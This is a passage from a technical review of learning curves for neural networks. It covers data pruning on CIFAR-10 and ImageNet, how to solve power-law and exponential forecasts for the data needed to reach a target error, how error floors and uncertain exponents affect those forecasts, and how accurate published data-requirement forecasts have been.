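An exponential requires ever more severe pruning, but severe pruning is where the usual scores do worst. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, trained ResNet-18 networks on chosen parts of CIFAR-10, with the same number of weight updates for every subset. These are the test errors:

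| Images kept | Random | Hardest by forgetting score | Coverage-centric selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 66.0% | 14.3% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 37.3% | 9.1% |
| 15,000 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| 25,000 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 35,000 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Training on the hardest 25,000 images gave as low a test error as training on all 50,000, about 4.8%. With only 5,000 images, selecting by the same forgetting score gave three times the error of random pruning. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage of the data. Easy images tend to come from the crowded parts of the data, so a subset without them leaves the most common kinds of test image without close neighbours. To check this, they measured the average distance, in a network's features, from a test image to the nearest kept image. With 5,000 images, it was 0.631 for the forgetting score and 0.589 for random pruning.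 With 35,000, the two were nearly equal.

Their solution discards some of the hardest images, which are often mislabelled, then divides the rest into bands by difficulty and draws about equally from each band. It beat random pruning at every size in the table, and by about five points on ImageNet with 10% of the images kept. But they had to search for the best number of hard images to discard, which takes extra computation.

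Test error on CIFAR-10 with chosen training examples falls close to a power law, not exponentially. Between 5,000 and 25,000 images, the local decay rate dropped from 0.091 to 0.035 per 1,000 images, while the log-log slope stayed between 0.63 and 0.68. Interpolating the results for random examples shows that 5,000 chosen images matched about 8,000 random ones, 10,000 matched 15,000, and 25,000 matched about 46,000. The advantage stayed between 1.5 and 1.8 times, much as data augmentation lowers a power law without changing its exponent much.

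Readers could also misread the curve in the forgetting-score column. Error falls by a factor of eight between 10,000 and 25,000 images, far faster than a power law would predict. The drop is this steep because the 10,000-image subset was much worse than a random subset of the same size.

### Proofs that ranking can fail

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved that the collapse can persist no matter how many images you collect. When the pool is very large, keeping the top share r by score amounts to keeping only the examples in a fixed region. The new network then learns the best rule for that region, which may differ from the best rule for all the data, a bias that a random subset doesn't have.

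One theorem covers classification into two groups when the score uses the labels and some inputs can carry either label. If pruning keeps less than some share r of the examples, a large enough network never reaches its lowest possible error. Another theorem shows that for almost any score, including ones that ignore labels, severe pruning fails on at least one data source.

Their example with a simple linear model shows why. They ranked examples by the model's error on them, which favours examples near the decision boundary and examples far from it with an unlikely label. Under severe pruning only the second kind remains, so when they kept 20% of the data, most of the remaining examples had the wrong label for their region.

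Ayed and Hayou also propose a correction that takes 90% of the kept examples from the top of the ranking and draws the other 10% at random from the rest. The random examples get more weight, which removes the bias. If 20% of the pool is kept, each random example counts 41 times as much as a top-ranked one. In the linear example, this method needed a third to a half as much data as random pruning when it kept a moderate share of the pool, but random pruning was better again when only 10% was kept.

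With a small neural network, an error-based ranking beat the power law on artificial data with a linear boundary, but did poorly on two nonlinear datasets when it kept few examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three scores did worse than random pruning when less than about 30% of the training data remained. The correction helped, sometimes enough to beat random pruning. Ayed and Hayou consider it an open question whether it can also beat the power law.

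The proofs don't contradict the perceptron theory, because its teacher never gives the same input two different labels and its boundary is linear. Real photographs satisfy neither condition. The theorems assume an unlimited pool and a network of fixed size, and "large enough" could mean unrealistically large. But the CIFAR failures show that the problem arises in ordinary networks too.

### Later theory and attempts at reproduction

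More recent theory has narrowed the conditions under which keeping hard examples helps. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derived exact error formulas for a linear classifier when both the labels and the ranking of examples by difficulty can be wrong. In their simulations, keeping only hard examples beat training on everything when data was plentiful and the labels were accurate. With little data or poor labels, training on the full dataset was best. If the dataset must be pruned and the labels are poor, the theory predicts that keeping easy examples is better, provided the ranking is very good.

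They tested this on ImageNet with vision transformers. A first network, trained on part of the dataset, supplied labels and difficulty scores for training a second one. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first network was trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million, with results close to those from the true labels.

The theory also offers an explanation for why language models sometimes do better with less training data and sometimes with more. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen from 59,000 solved 56.7%, while one trained on all 59,000 solved 53.3%. But in tests on only the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model was already good at most of the problems and needed only refinement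 on them, while the hardest ones required much more data.

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) applies a similar analysis to synthetic training examples and gives a formula for a linear classifier's error after pruning. Neither theory implies that pruning generally leads to exponential decay. When Dohmatob and colleagues varied n in their simulations, they saw power-law scaling.

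No one seems to have independently reproduced the SVHN exponential. Later work has reproduced the more modest result that a well-chosen subset can match a larger random one, especially when a large share of the pool is kept.

A convincing test would need a much larger pool. If error with randomly chosen training images falls as a power law with exponent 0.5, halving it three times takes 64 times as many images, so a study that starts with a pool of 50,000 would need 3.2 million. CIFAR-5m, an enlarged CIFAR-like dataset, is big enough. An experimenter could increase M, keep a smaller share each time, and check whether each halving of the error takes the same number of additional kept images.

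## The data needed to reach a target error under each shape

The standard way to forecast how much data a model needs is to fit a learning-curve formula to the errors measured so far and solve it for n*, the number of training images at which the error reaches a target E*. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual situation, in which a team has a small dataset and a model that misses its target. Each round of collecting and labelling is slow and expensive, so the team wants to add as few images as possible within a limited number of rounds.

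### Solving each formula for n

Suppose a network has error E₁ at n₁ images. Under exponential decay its error at n* images is E₁·2^(−(n* − n₁)/h). Setting this equal to E* and taking base-2 logarithms gives

n* = n₁ + h·log₂(E₁/E*).

The logarithm counts the halvings between the current error and the target, and each halving costs h images. Under a power law the error at n* is E₁·(n*/n₁)^(−b), which gives

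n* = n₁·(E₁/E*)^(1/b).

The ratio E₁/E* determines how many images to add if error falls exponentially, and by what factor to multiply the dataset if error follows a power law.

With an error floor, only the part of the error above F shrinks, so each error is replaced by its distance from the floor:

n* = n₁ + h·log₂((E₁ − F)/(E* − F)) for the exponential,

n* = n₁·((E₁ − F)/(E* − F))^(1/b) for the power law.

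As the target error E* approaches the floor F, the required training-set size n* grows without limit. Whatever the curve's shape, no amount of data is enough to reach a target at or below F.

### A worked forecast

The noise-free power law from the test of log-error plots gives 16.5% error at 8,000 images and 12.5% at 16,000. An exponential through those two points has h = 20,000, and a power law has b = 0.4. The last two columns of the table use both formulas refit through the same points with a floor of 0.5%, which changes h to about 19,300 and b to 0.414.

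| Target error | Exponential, no floor | Power law, no floor | Exponential, F = 0.5% | Power law, F = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22,400 | 28,000 | 22,500 | 28,100 |
| 5% | 42,400 | 158,000 | 43,300 | 171,000 |
| 2% | 68,900 | 1.6 million | 73,900 | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 88,900 | 8.8 million | 104,000 | 34 million |
| 0.5% | 109,000 | 50 million | never | never |

The choice of shape hardly affects the forecast for a target error of 10%. The two forecasts without a floor differ by a factor of almost four at 5% and by a factor of a hundred at 1%, although their curves agree exactly at both fitted points.

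The true curve here is the power law, so a team that trusts the exponential collects too few images. If it collects 42,400 to reach 5% error, it gets 8.5%, and if it collects 88,900 to reach 1%, it gets 6.3%. If the curve were really exponential, a team that trusted the power law would buy 158,000 images to reach 5%, nearly four times as many as it needed, and end up at 0.09%. With a 1% target it would probably give up, because it would expect to need 8.8 million labelled images, more than most projects can afford.

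The exponential with a floor of 11.1% also fits this curve from 4,000 to 16,000 images, and it implies that no amount of data would reduce the error to even 10%.

### Why small exponents make forecasts fragile

Novikov puts the practical question as how much to enlarge the sample to cut the error by half. On a power law the answer is 2^(1/b), whatever the current error:

| Exponent b | Drop in error from doubling the data | Data multiple that halves the error | Same multiple if b is 0.01 lower | Same multiple if b is 0.01 higher |
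|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 | 2,212 | 545 |

An uncertainty of 0.01 in b is harmless at 0.5. At 0.1 it changes the answer by a factor of about two in either direction. The reason is that b appears as 1/b in the exponent, so

ln(n*/n₁) = ln(E₁/E*)/b.

A small mistake δ in b shifts ln n* by about δ·ln(E₁/E*)/b². The shift is 25 times as large at b = 0.1 as at b = 0.5, and it grows as the target error E* gets lower.

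The made-up curve has a comfortable exponent of 0.4, but a 1% target is far away. Holding the error at 16,000 images at 12.5% and changing only b gives:

| Exponent b | Images for 5% | Images for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 339,000 | 73 million |
| 0.35 | 219,000 | 22 million |
| 0.40 | 158,000 | 8.8 million |
| 0.45 | 123,000 | 4.4 million |
| 0.50 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |

Chance could easily produce a mistaken exponent of 0.35. If each error rate is measured on a separate test set of 10,000 images, the exponent fitted from the two points has a standard error of about 0.05 from chance alone. The same amount of noise moves the exponential's forecast of the data needed for 1% error only between about 81,000 and 99,000 images.

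Measuring over a wider range of n makes the forecast much more precise. Using five sizes from 1,000 to 16,000 images would cut the standard error of b to about 0.01, and the forecast for 1% error would then lie between roughly 7.6 and 10.4 million images. This assumes that the curve keeps the same shape up to 10 million images and that training runs add no noise of their own.

In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, 127 graduate students followed the same written protocol with the same random seed, but their fitted exponents for the same dataset and model differed by about 14% on average. They differed because the protocol left open details such as how to handle missing values. If an exponent of b = 0.4 were off by 14% in either direction, the forecast for reaching 1% test error could fall anywhere between about 4 and 26 million images.

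That study also shows how a very small exponent can inflate a forecast. Its target was a ranking error of 0.15, meaning a 15% chance that the classifier ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. For a linear model on a credit dataset of 1,000 rows, the fitted exponent was 0.038 and the forecast was 2.8 billion rows. The study marks any forecast more than ten times the largest measured n as unreliable, and takes this one to mean the target is unattainable.

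Rounding the exponent can also change the forecast. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, projected how much more data several kinds of network would need to reach expert-chosen targets. For language models that predict one character at a time, they forecast that cutting the loss from 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character would take 971 times as much data. That figure matches an exponent of 0.090, but their table lists 0.092, which would give about 836 times. The 2017 measurements by Hestness and colleagues gave exponents of 0.0936 with one optimiser and 0.0954 with another, which correspond to about 745 and 658 times as much data. Any of these exponents would describe the measured curve about equally well.

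Near the target, a small relative miss in the predicted error E also becomes a relative miss in n about 1/b times as large. If the forecast is 5.0% and the network gets 5.2%, the data estimate is about 10% too low when b = 0.4 and almost a third too low when b = 0.1. On ImageNet, Lucas and colleagues found that forecasts that missed the accuracy by a few points missed the data requirement by more than 100,000 images.

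Too little tuning probably makes b look steeper than it is and the data forecast too low. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 34 million weights and tried to predict the loss of larger ones. With 4 combinations of training settings per size, they saw no power law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were the most sensitive to their settings, so someone who tunes too little will probably measure too high an error at the small end of the curve. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even with thorough tuning.

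### What a floor does to the forecast

An error floor of 0.5% is realistic for CIFAR-10, based on the share of test labels that Northcutt and colleagues found doubtful. In the worked forecast, this floor increases the data needed to reach 5% error by about 2% under the exponential and 8% under the power law. For a 1% target, it adds 18% under the exponential and nearly quadruples the power law's forecast, from 8.8 million to 34 million images.

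The floor matters more as the target gets closer to it. If the floor were 0.9%, reaching 1% error would take about 145,000 images under the exponential and about 1.1 billion under the power law. Raising the floor from 0.5% to 0.9% would add about 40,000 images under the exponential, but under the power law it would determine whether the project was possible.

In the tabular study, one target was just above the floor. A model predicting which telephone customers will leave had a fitted floor of 0.137 and a target of 0.15, and was forecast to need about 16,500 rows. If the floor were 0.145 and the other constants stayed the same, the forecast would be about ten times larger. Shifts of that size are common when a floor is estimated from a few points, as Hoiem and colleagues found with image classifiers.

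Overestimating the floor makes reachable targets look impossible. A team that trusted the inflated CIFAR-10 estimate that Ushio and colleagues criticise would have stopped collecting data too soon, since a vision transformer mislabels only 0.05% of test images in the two-class version of that task.

### An ImageNet forecast

The image-classification projection in Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) shows how much the data requirement depends on the assumed shape. It starts from a top-1 error of 19.4% on 1.3 million ImageNet images and sets a target of 5%. Under a power law with b = 0.309, the dataset must grow by a factor of 81, to about 103 million images.

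They did not consider an exponential. If the curve became exponential at 1.3 million images, with the same slope at that point, the error would halve every 2.9 million images and reach 5% at about 7 million. The power-law forecast for 5% error is about 15 times larger.

Their calculation also leaves out the error floor. With a floor of 2% and the same exponent, the forecast rises from 103 million images to about 380 million. A 5% target is also awkward because more than 5% of ImageNet's validation images have doubtful labels. A network that labelled every image correctly could miss the target, and one that had learned some of the labelling mistakes might reach it.

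Under a power law, reaching the target error takes a larger network as well as more images. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos estimate that the network would need 12 times as many weights to make use of the bigger dataset. With 81 times the images as well, each pass through the data would take nearly 1,000 times as much arithmetic. They estimate that one pass would take 84 days on a single chip of the kind then available.

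### Planning for high reliability

The two shapes require different amounts of data when a product has to be very reliable. To cut the error of the classifier in the worked example from 1% to 0.1%, the exponential requires another 66,000 images beyond the 89,000 that reached 1%. On the power law, 0.1% error requires 316 times as many images as 1% does, or about 2.8 billion. Each halving of error on the power law multiplies the dataset by 5.7, so it takes more new images than all the earlier halvings together.

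A team that expects an exponential should therefore keep collecting data, because once the error has started to fall, reaching a very low error takes little more data. A team that expects a power law should spend much less on random images and look for ways to lower the whole curve, such as pre-training or a better network. On a power law with b = 0.4 and no floor, a change that cuts the error by a quarter at every n helps about as much as doubling the dataset.

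If the team doesn't know the curve's shape, it can collect enough data to test it before committing to the full amount. In the worked example, going from 16,000 to 32,000 images should reduce error to 7.2% if the curve is exponential and 9.5% if it is a power law. With 10,000 test images per measurement, that gap is about three standard errors, after allowing for noise in the two points used to fit the exponential. A result near 9.5% could also come from an exponential with a floor, in which case the target error might be unreachable with any amount of data.

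Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, build this caution into the forecast. Their method limits each round of data collection to the largest dataset at which the prediction's uncertainty stays below a set threshold, then refits the curve with the new measurement. They designed it for teams that start with about five images per class. At those sizes the error often falls more slowly than it will later, so a power law fitted to the first few points greatly overestimates the data needed.

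### What chosen examples would change

All these forecasts assume that new images are drawn at random. To motivate data pruning, Sorscher and colleagues note that going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much random data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18. If error fell exponentially with the number of chosen examples, a modest number of additional ones would be enough, about 11,700 with the h of 20,000 from the worked example.

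Pruning doesn't reduce the number of images a team has to collect. If test error from training on the pool follows the power law in the worked example, reaching 1% error still takes about 8.8 million images. If error under an ideal selection rule followed the exponential, the team would need to label only 89,000 of them.

How much pruning saves depends on prices. If collecting an image costs a tenth of a cent and labelling one costs ten cents, collecting and labelling 8.8 million random images would cost about $890,000. Collecting the same pool but labelling only the chosen 89,000 would cost about $18,000, half of it for collection. If collecting an image cost as much as labelling it, as it might with medical scans, pruning would save less than half the total.

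Nobody has a selection rule that good for photographs. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues measured gains closer to a fixed multiplier, with each chosen image worth 1.5 to 1.8 random ones. In the worked example, that would cut the labelled images needed for 1% error from 8.8 million to between 4.9 and 5.9 million. Halving the error again would still take 5.7 times as many images.

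## How accurate data forecasts have been

Anyone with a large labelled dataset can test a forecasting method without collecting more data. They hide most of the images, fit a formula to the errors measured on the rest, and compare its forecast with the results on the full set.

Lucas and colleagues did this for seven tasks. Three were image classification with ResNets, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The others involved finding objects in photographs or labelling every part of a street scene. To forecast from the first 10% of CIFAR-10, they trained networks on 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the images, fitted a formula to the five accuracies, and checked it against networks trained on more. They tried four formulas for accuracy in per cent, each with three constants:

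| Formula | Accuracy at n images | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | θ₁·n^θ₂ + θ₃ | nears a ceiling if θ₂ is negative, otherwise rises without limit |
| Arctan | (200/π)·arctan(θ₁·(π/2)·n + θ₂) + θ₃ | nears a ceiling, with a gap that shrinks as 1/n |
| Logarithm | θ₁·ln(n + θ₂) + θ₃ | rises without limit |
| Algebraic root | 100n/(1 + (θ₁·n)^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃ | nears a ceiling, with a gap that shrinks as n^(−θ₂) |

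None of the four curves is an exponential, so the study doesn't compare the two shapes directly, but it does show how much forecasts from reasonable curves can differ. The next table gives the root-mean-square forecast error in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Share used for the fit | Power law | Arctan | Logarithm | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 39.0 | 8.0 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
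| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 34.4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 5.5 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

With half of the data, every formula did fairly well, and with a tenth, nearly all of them failed. The power law's 39-point miss on CIFAR-10 seems too large to come from the curve's shape alone. Its forecasts in this study were usually too high, and if this one was too, it almost certainly exceeded 100% accuracy. The formula allows that because θ₂ can be positive.

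Jain and colleagues repeated the CIFAR test with their own training recipe. They fitted the standard power law as a straight line through log error against log n, so it cannot predict an error below zero. Fitted to 2% to 10% of the images, it missed by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100, while arctan missed by 2.9 and 19.4. They caution that their results may not be comparable with the original test's because the subsets and recipes differ, but the fortyfold gap between the two on CIFAR-10 suggests that the fitting method matters at least as much as the formula.

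The 0.9-point result is also some of the best evidence for using a power law to forecast error. The forecast extended a curve fitted to at most 5,000 images to as many as 50,000. An exponential without a floor, fitted to the same five points, would almost certainly have predicted an error near zero well before 50,000 images.

### From a miss in accuracy to a miss in images

A good forecast of accuracy doesn't guarantee a good forecast of n*, which is what a team buying data cares about. On ImageNet, Lucas and colleagues needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Formulas fitted on the first 600,000 images mispredicted accuracy at 900,000 images by 1 to 6 points, and the number of images needed for 67% accuracy by 120,000 to 310,000. At worst, a team would have collected 34% fewer images than it needed.

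Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 on ImageNet. With that exponent, changing the error by one point from 33% takes about 90,000 images.

A formula can predict accuracy relatively well and still greatly overestimate how much data is needed. With 10% of ImageNet as the starting data, arctan had the smallest accuracy error of the four formulas, 3.2 points, but it was also the most expensive. Following it would have meant collecting about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times the true requirement. An arctan curve levels off early, so if it runs a few points too low near the target, it reaches the target only at a much larger dataset size, or never.

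To see how this affects a real project, they simulated data collection from start to finish. A team starts with 10% of a dataset and a target accuracy. It fits a formula to its accuracy measurements, collects the forecast number of images, retrains the network, and adds the new measurement to the fit. If the network still misses the target, the team starts another round, up to a fixed limit. The simulation estimated each accuracy by linear interpolation between the results of networks that the researchers had already trained, instead of retraining each time.

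Forecasts from the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root mostly led to collecting too little data, and more rounds of collection helped. Each round adds a measurement closer to the target, so the next forecast extrapolates a shorter distance. More rounds can't help when a formula overestimates the data needed, because the team has already paid for the images by the time it finds out.

To correct for the shortfall, they add a few points of accuracy to the target. They chose a correction just large enough for the method to reach every target on CIFAR-10, then used the same correction on the other datasets. The table shows the number of images the power law collected divided by the number needed, for the target where this ratio was lowest. A value of 1 means it collected exactly enough.

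| Task | Rounds | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Street scenes mapped from above | 1 | 0.58 | 24.6 |
| Street scenes mapped from above | 3 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| Street scenes mapped from above | 5 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

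With five rounds and the correction, the three formulas that tend to underestimate the data needed collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the necessary amount for every target on every dataset. With a single round, the correction could fail badly. On the street scenes, a margin learned on CIFAR-10 moved the target to a point where the learning curve was nearly flat.

A team with only one round of data collection left can still forecast a range. Lucas and colleagues fitted eight formulas and used the lowest and highest forecasts as the ends of the range. On the classification datasets, the true requirement fell within it more than 80% of the time. But the range can be too wide to plan with. For 3D object detection in street scenes, it ran from about half to 31 times the true requirement when the team started with 10% of the data.

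### Too few images per class

Jain and colleagues tested forecasts that start from about five images per class, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. On a log-log plot, the error fell slowly at first, then more and more steeply, before settling into a straight line. A power law fitted to the slow early part therefore has too small an exponent.

Zhouluo's ResNet-18 measurements show the effect even at larger sizes. Suppose a team had two of his errors and wanted the error that the network in fact reached at 50,000 images, which was 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. These are the forecasts of n* from formulas without a floor, drawn through the two points:

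| Points used | CIFAR-10, power law | CIFAR-10, exponential | CIFAR-100, power law | CIFAR-100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 10,000 | 36,900 | 19,400 | 391,000 | 36,400 |
| 20,000 and 30,000 | 51,100 | 43,200 | 41,100 | 37,700 |

The power law's worst forecast, nearly eight times too high, came from CIFAR-100 at 5,000 and 10,000 images, or only 50 and 100 per class, where error was still falling slowly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class, the power law's forecast was 26% too low from the first pair of points and almost exactly right from the second. The exponential's forecasts were too low all four times, by 14% to 61%. It missed by less than the power law in the first CIFAR-100 row, but this was partly luck, because the real curve at that stage bent downward on a log-log plot, as an exponential does.

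The formula that Jain and colleagues propose has two pieces:

ln E = θ₁ + θ₂·ln n + θ₃·(ln n)² up to a switching size n₀,

and beyond n₀ a straight line that continues with the slope the first piece had reached, θ₂ + 2θ₃·ln n₀. The second piece is an ordinary power law. Five measurements are enough to fit the three constants, but many values of n₀ fit five points about equally well. So they trained a random forest, which averages the guesses of many decision trees, on learning curves from other datasets and let it guess n₀ for the new one. Most guesses were within a factor of three of the best value, and the forecasts tolerated errors of that size.

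A test on 16 classification datasets compared a plain power law with a two-piece version. Both were fitted mostly on one to five images per class and used to forecast accuracy at sizes up to the full dataset. The average error was 9.2 points for the plain power law and 5.8 for the two-piece version, which was more accurate on 12 of the 16 datasets. The two-piece version reduced the error from 6.7 points to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, but increased it from 2.6 to 4.0 on a dataset of bird species. Fitting on more data helped more than changing the formula. With 30% of each dataset, the error was 3.2 points for the plain power law and 1.6 for the two-piece version. With half of each dataset, the errors were 1.4 and 0.8.

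They then forecast how much data each network would need to reach the accuracy it had achieved with 90% of its dataset. From a few images per class, the power law forecast more than a thousand times the true requirement on three datasets, including CIFAR-10, and about 40 times the requirement on a fourth, a set of aircraft photographs. The two-piece formula improved some of these forecasts and made others worse. Used on its own, it forecast about 70 times the requirement on the same aircraft photographs and 90 times on pictures of cassava leaves.

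Most of the improvement came from limiting how much data is collected in each round. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the size where three standard deviations of the forecast accuracy reach 5 points. With that limit and up to five rounds, the method ended with 0.8 to 2.3 times the data needed on all 16 datasets. In Jain and colleagues' illustrative example, the power law's estimate was 12 times the data needed. The two-piece formula's estimate was 1.9 times in one step, and 1.2 times in two steps with the limit.

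Both studies reach similar conclusions. Whichever formula a team uses, a forecast is usually accurate enough to guide data purchases when the training set doubles once or twice, but mostly not when it grows fiftyfold.

### Adding the size of the network

A curve fitted at one network size can reflect the limits of the network as well as those of the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted error as a joint function of network size and training-set size, so they could also use measurements from small networks, which take less compute to train. Lucas and colleagues agree that this improves extrapolation but note that it needs about twice as many training runs. Jain and colleagues report that Rosenfeld's formula did poorly when the starting set had only a few images per class.

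*Practical Scaling Laws* takes the joint approach further. Let w be the number of weights, n the number of different training images, and t the number of images the network processes, counting repeats. The formula is

loss = L_F + (L₀ − L_F)·q/(1 + q), where q = k₁/w^α + k₂/t^β + k₃·w^γ/n^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing, which for CIFAR-100 is ln 100, or 4.61. L_F is the loss that remains with unlimited data, weights and training. The three terms of q represent a network that is too small, too little training, and too few images for the network's size. The loss is close to L_F plus a sum of power laws when q is small, and flattens out at L₀ when q is large. The formula therefore includes the slow start that a plain power law can't fit.

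If a team adds images but keeps the same network and the same amount of training, the first two terms of q never shrink, so they look exactly like an error floor. A floor F fitted to such a curve therefore partly describes the network and the training schedule, and a larger network could go below it. This may explain the implausibly high floors in the exponential fits to Zhouluo's CIFAR-100 errors.

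Each test held out either the tenth or so of training runs that used the most compute or all runs on the largest dataset. For CIFAR-100, the second test meant forecasting the loss at 50,000 images from runs with at most 25,000. Across nine sets of training runs, the new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, including both on CIFAR-100. The two exceptions were the high-compute runs of a small language model and the largest MNIST training set. On the high-compute CIFAR-100 runs, the standard formula, a sum of two power laws plus a floor, was off by about 17%, and a version that discounts repeated examples was off by about 9%.

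A formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), which also levels off at both ends but has only one axis, missed by about 13% in that test. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had argued for judging scaling formulas by how well they extrapolate rather than how closely they fit, and later studies have mostly adopted that standard. Caballero and colleagues (2022) let the log-log line break smoothly from one slope to another as many times as the user chooses, so their formula can describe a slow start, a power law and a levelling off, or even a stretch where the loss rises. It needs three constants plus three more for each break, so a curve with two breaks needs nine, which is more than the number of measurements most teams have.

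*Practical Scaling Laws* uses a formula with eight constants and forecasts loss, whereas people buying data usually have a target error rate. Its CIFAR-100 data test also covers only one doubling of the training set. Still, none of the formulas that did well in these tests contains an exponential in n.

### Curves that rise or cross

All four formulas that Lucas and colleagues fitted assume that accuracy keeps rising with training-set size, but by smaller and smaller amounts. About 14% of the tabular-data curves in LCDB 1.1 violate that assumption. Yan and colleagues report that such curves are harder to fit and make it harder to choose the better of two methods from small samples.

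A small bump in the learning curve can ruin a forecast. Suppose a network has an error of 20% at 1,000 examples and 18% at 2,000, and the target is 15%. A power law through these points predicts that the network will need about 6,600 examples. If the error then rises to 19% at 4,000 examples, the best straight-line fit to all three points on a log-log plot has an exponent of 0.037, and the forecast increases to about 1.2 million. If the bump is temporary, the first forecast may be more accurate. Repeated runs at 4,000 examples would show whether the rise was noise, and a measurement at 8,000 would show whether it lasts.

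When learning curves cross, a team can also go wrong by accurately forecasting the curve of the wrong network. In the plant-image study, the frozen network did better at 1,000 images. A team that chose it for that reason and forecast only its curve would collect more data than it needed.

How often this happens to deep image classifiers is less clear. Jain and colleagues looked for rising stretches and saturation in the curves of their 26 classification and detection datasets and found neither. The 14% figure from LCDB 1.1 is probably too high for large photograph collections, because tabular datasets are usually much smaller and many of the learners in LCDB 1.1 are not neural networks.

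### Long-range forecasts for ImageNet

Some forecasts cover years of progress by a whole field. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated the computing power needed to lower ImageNet error. Its curve plots error against computation rather than training-set size n, and it includes improvements in method because it uses published results from many different networks. Researchers have still used it for the same kind of forecast.

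They found that computation grew as a high power of 1/E. The power was 9 (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9) when they estimated computation from the arithmetic in one pass through the network, and about 14 when they estimated it from the hardware and the training time. The best error at the time was 11.5%. They calculated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation, or about 10^28 operations, and cost around $100 billion.

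They also fitted a second formula, which they call exponential, and it described the data about equally well. In this formula, computation grows exponentially as the error falls, so progress is slower than under a power law. An exponential learning curve, by contrast, means faster progress than a power law. For the same 5% target, which was less than half the current error, the second formula gave about 10^36 operations, 100 million times the power-law forecast.

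Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022, when the best error was 9.0%. Their new estimate, based on the arithmetic operations in the networks, was that computation grows as about the 12.5th power of 1/error. Each halving of the error would therefore take more than 5,000 times as much computation, with an interval of about 1,500 to 17,500 times. They forecast that reaching the 5% target would take 567 times the computation used at the time, about 10^26 operations, and cost around $1 billion.

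The forecast for the same target fell a hundredfold in two years. The revised fit puts a 9% error at about 10^23 operations, the same order of magnitude that the first version gave for 11.5%. With the earlier power of 14, cutting the error from 11.5% to 9% should have taken about 30 times as much computation. The operation counts are rounded to powers of ten, so the comparison is rough, but better methods and a larger collection of results had clearly shifted the curve.

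Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to reach their targets at those costs, and so far they have been right about ImageNet. In April 2026, the top model on the leaderboard site Codesota (2026) was still CoCa, the Google model that led in 2022, with 91.0% accuracy.

That is only weak support for the formula, because a benchmark can also stall when its labels are unreliable. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) cites estimates that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from several classes, but the usual scoring accepts only one label per image. The best networks already scored above 95% when every correct label was accepted. Developers have little reason to spend $1 billion on training to gain the last few points on ImageNet, so nobody has tried the experiment that the forecast describes.

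The revised paper warns that forecasts from small experiments can be too optimistic. If a researcher shrinks a leading network and its error rises quickly, the network appears to improve quickly with scale. Extending the reported curve for the NASNet family to the computation used by one of the largest vision networks gives an error of 6.85%, more than two points below the best result anyone had obtained. A data curve can mislead in the same way if the researcher tuned the settings only on the full dataset.

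### What a data curve leaves out

A learning curve in n holds everything else fixed, including the network, the training procedure and any pre-training. This isolates the effect of data, but it also means a forecast from the curve goes out of date when any of those change.

On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, Zhouluo's ResNet-18 had an error of 14.4%, and the one that Zheng and colleagues trained with a stronger recipe had about 4.8%. A team extending Zhouluo's curve at its last measured slope, 0.39, would have forecast needing about 840,000 images to reach 4.8%, about 17 times as many as the stronger recipe used.

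The slopes also differed. Between 5,000 and 50,000 random images, the average log-log slope was 0.40 for Zhouluo and 0.64 for Zheng and colleagues. The lowest CIFAR-10 error that Thompson and colleagues list is 0.5%, from a vision transformer pretrained on a far larger set of other images. On Zhouluo's curve, reaching that error would take more than 250 million images.

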